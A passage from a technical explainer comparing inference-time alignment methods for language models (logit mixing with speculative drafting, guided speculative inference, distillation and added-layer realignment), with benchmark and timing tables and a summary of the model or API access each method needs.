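| One | 24.9 ms | 22.8 ms | 1.00 → 0.80 |
| Two | 48.4–49.3 ms | 30.4–33.0 ms | 2.00 → 1.03–1.12 |
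| Four | 97.0 ms | 43.3–46.1 ms | 4.00 → 1.32–1.44 |

Dekoninck and colleagues describe the remaining overhead as marginal. With two terms, that is fair for the number of calls, but the time per token was still 22% to 33% higher than for the ordinary single model. With four terms, it was 74% to 85% higher.

This saves time but not computation, because every model still has to process every token of the answer, as well as any drafted tokens that the decoder discards. The figure in the first table for mixing two 70B models would therefore still be at least 2.0.

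The test also used fairly mild mixtures. In the two-term sums, the added prompt had one third of the total weight. Calls per token increased with that weight because the decoder rejected more of the draft. Extrapolation with λ well above 1 would probably gain less from drafting. Drafting from the aligned model should help when λ is close to 1, because the mixture then resembles that model.

This approach does not help with classifiers that score the text so far, because the procedure has to evaluate them at every token. The same would apply to ARGS and its reward model.

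### Guided speculative inference

Drafting can also make best-of-n faster, but ordinary speculative decoding works poorly with best-of-n. Both use the GPU's spare capacity, so generating many candidates leaves little for checking drafts. Geuter and colleagues cite tests in which, at larger batch sizes, an advanced form of speculative decoding produced up to 50% fewer tokens per second than the large model alone.

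Their own method, guided speculative inference, has a small model π_S write the candidates and a large model π_B only read them. It builds a solution one reasoning step at a time:

1. Draw n candidate steps from the small model.
2. Score the solution so far with each candidate added, using a reward model trained on partial solutions.
3. Have the large model read the candidates to find the probability it would have given each one.
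4. Compute a corrected score for each candidate, r + β log(π_B/π_S), and select one with probability proportional to exp(corrected score/β).
5. If the selected candidate's corrected score is at least 0.5, keep it. Otherwise, draw n steps from the large model and select one by soft best-of-n.

The correction compensates for sampling from the small model instead of the large one. If the small model writes a step twice as often as the large model would, the correction halves that step's weight. Multiplying π_S by exp(corrected score/β) gives π_B exp(r/β), the large model's tilted distribution.

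Geuter and colleagues prove that steps 1 to 4 approach this distribution as n grows. For rewards between 0 and 1, the number of candidates that guarantees a KL divergence of at most ε is

n = ( (χ² + 1) · exp(2/β) − 1 ) / (exp(ε) − 1)

where χ² measures how much the two models differ. It averaged 1.5 for one pair of models in their experiments and 3.9 for the other. With χ² = 2 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 201 candidates at β = 1. The experiments used β = 0.05, for which it gives more than 10¹⁸. The researchers advise against using the bound to choose settings, and it offers no assurance at the settings they tested. The case for the method therefore depends on its measured performance.

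The experiments used a 1.5B model to draft for a 7B one (Qwen2.5-Math) and a 1.7B model to draft for a 14B one (Qwen3). The table gives average accuracy over five sets of mostly mathematical and scientific questions. Multiplying the reported time per step by the number of steps gives the time per problem.

| Models and candidates | Small model, soft best-of-n | Guided speculative | Large model, soft best-of-n | Time, guided speculative | Time, large model |
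|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, n = 4 | 55.5% | 59.5% | 61.3% | 4.6 s | 5.8 s |
| Qwen2.5-Math, n = 16 | 57.8% | 60.0% | 62.1% | 8.2 s | 9.9 s |
| Qwen3, n = 4 | 56.6% | 65.2% | 68.9% | 15.0 s | 20.7 s |
| Qwen3, n = 16 | 58.5% | 66.9% | 69.4% | 33.3 s | 45.1 s |

At the same n, the method was 17% to 28% faster than soft best-of-n with the large model but 1.8 to 3.7 percentage points less accurate. It beat reward-guided speculative decoding, an earlier method that uses only a draft's reward to decide whether to keep it. The earlier method accepted at least 95% of drafts in these four settings, so it performed much like the small model.

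Guided speculative inference compares less favourably when the methods use different values of n. With Qwen3, soft best-of-4 from the large model was faster and more accurate than guided speculative inference with 16 candidates. A single sample from the large model scored 67.5%, compared with 67.2% for guided speculative inference with 256 candidates. With Qwen2.5-Math, a single sample scored 58.2%, which guided speculative inference exceeded with four or more candidates.

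The computation does not fall either, because the large model still processes every candidate. By the same kind of arithmetic as above, each step for Qwen3 with four candidates takes about 20% more computation than soft best-of-n with the large model. The reward model also took up a significant share of the running time, so a smaller one would speed up both methods.

### Putting the mixture into one model

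An operator who has chosen a value of λ can avoid running two models by distilling the mixture into one, as Zhu and colleagues did with the 1.5B reasoning models described earlier. Their student trained for only 200 steps of 16 examples each, a small fraction of the work that went into DeepScaleR, the aligned model. The training examples were between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens long, but the student's reasoning was also shorter on problems with a limit of 16,000 tokens.

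Zhu and colleagues also repeated the process, using the student as the aligned model for a new mixture. This cut the number of tokens by 54.6% relative to the reference model, compared with 33.9% for DeepScaleR. They report no loss of performance, but they are comparing the new student with the reference model, not with DeepScaleR. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the new student solved 29.2% of the problems, the reference model 30.0% and DeepScaleR 37.5%. When they repeated the process again, the score fell to 14.6%.

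Distillation fixes λ, so changing it requires training another student. In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) keep λ adjustable by having one network produce both sets of logits. They copy the network's first layer, place the copy in front of the original layers and set some of its weights to zero, so that at first it passes its input on unchanged. They then train only this new layer, using DPO.

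During generation, the network processes the text along two paths. One includes the new layer and produces aligned logits, and the other skips it and produces reference logits. The decoder mixes the two sets of logits with λ, as in DeRa.

This design removes most of the extra weight memory. For Llama 3.1 8B, the new layer accounts for about 2% of the parameters. But both paths run through all the original layers, so the computation stays close to 2.0 times that of a single path, and the key-value cache doubles. The elapsed time may rise less, because the GPU can use the same weights for both paths at once.

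Training is also cheaper. *Flexible Realignment*, which uses the same design, reports 50 minutes for the added layer of Qwen2.5 7B and 3 hours 35 minutes for training the full model. It also compares the results with DeRa's on Arena-Hard:

| Model | Full DPO model | Added layer, λ = 1 | Added layer, λ = 2 | DeRa, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 15.6% | 14.8% | 15.3% | 9.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.6% | 11.0% | 21.8% | 19.8% |
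| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.5% | 45.1% | 50.3% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.2% | 24.4% | 34.3% | 36.3% |

The added layer nearly matched full training at λ = 1. At λ = 2, it did better than DeRa on the two smaller models and worse on the two larger ones.

It had more trouble with follow-up questions. For Qwen2.5 7B, its second-turn MT-Bench score fell from 6.70 at λ = 1 to 5.58 at λ = 2. Zhu, Zhang and Wang attribute this to the preference data, which contained only single-turn conversations. That cannot be the whole explanation, because DeRa scored 8.28 on the second turn at λ = 2 with the full DPO model, which was trained on the same data. Training only one layer probably contributes.

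An operator can partly avoid the problem by changing λ during the conversation. Using λ = 2 for the first answer and 0.3 for the second gave a second-turn score of 7.71. Accuracy on school arithmetic also fell as λ rose, from 82.2% at λ = 0 to 65.5% at λ = 2, so it helps to be able to lower λ for some tasks.

### What access each method needs

Someone who can download a model's weights can use any of these methods. If a company offers the model only through an API, the methods available depend on what the API returns.

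| Method | Access to the large model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n and its soft and pessimistic versions | Complete samples | A reward model |
| Block-wise search | Samples that continue a given text | A reward model, prefix scorer or small model pair |
| Guided speculative inference | Samples, and probabilities for text that another model wrote | A small model, and a reward model for partial solutions |
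| ARGS | Probabilities of the top few tokens at each step | A reward model |
| Mixing, multi-objective decoding, small-pair shifts and GenARM | Full logits at each step | Other models with the same vocabulary, or a conversion |
| Weight averaging | Weights | Models with the same architecture and starting parameters |
| Distillation or an added layer | Weights | Training data, and for distillation an aligned model |

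Byte-level mixing relaxes the requirement that the models share a vocabulary, but it still needs their token probabilities. Speculative rejection needs access to responses while the model is still generating them.

Through the API described in OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, which lists models up to GPT-6 Astra, customers can request up to 128 responses to one prompt and pay for the tokens in all of them. They can also request the log-probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, or add a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens. According to the page, support varies by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. EvoLink, a commercial vendor, lists log-probabilities and temperature among the settings that GPT-6 Astra rejects, but its blog is weaker evidence than OpenAI's documentation.

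Best-of-n uses only the first setting, and a customer can do without it by sending the same prompt several times. The customer then runs the reward model separately.

Mixing is awkward but possible in principle if a customer sees only the top 20 log-probabilities, because they could mix logits for those tokens and ignore the rest. Ignoring the other tokens would lose any that the small models favour but the large model ranks below 20th, although it would also remove many accidental tokens, like the stray number in the earlier example.

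Adjusting the logits directly is closer to proxy-tuning. A customer could subtract a small untuned model's logits from those of its tuned version and submit the difference as the adjustment. OpenAI's system would then add it to the large model's logits without revealing them.

The logit adjustment stays the same for the whole request, but proxy-tuning needs a new one for every token. Mixing from the top 20 tokens also requires the customer to choose each token before the model continues. Either approach would take 500 requests for a 500-token answer, and the provider would process about 125,000 tokens of earlier text unless it cached them. The interface would also have to continue an unfinished answer exactly where it stopped, which a chat interface may not do. Block-wise search also requires this, but with 100-token blocks it needs only five rounds of requests.
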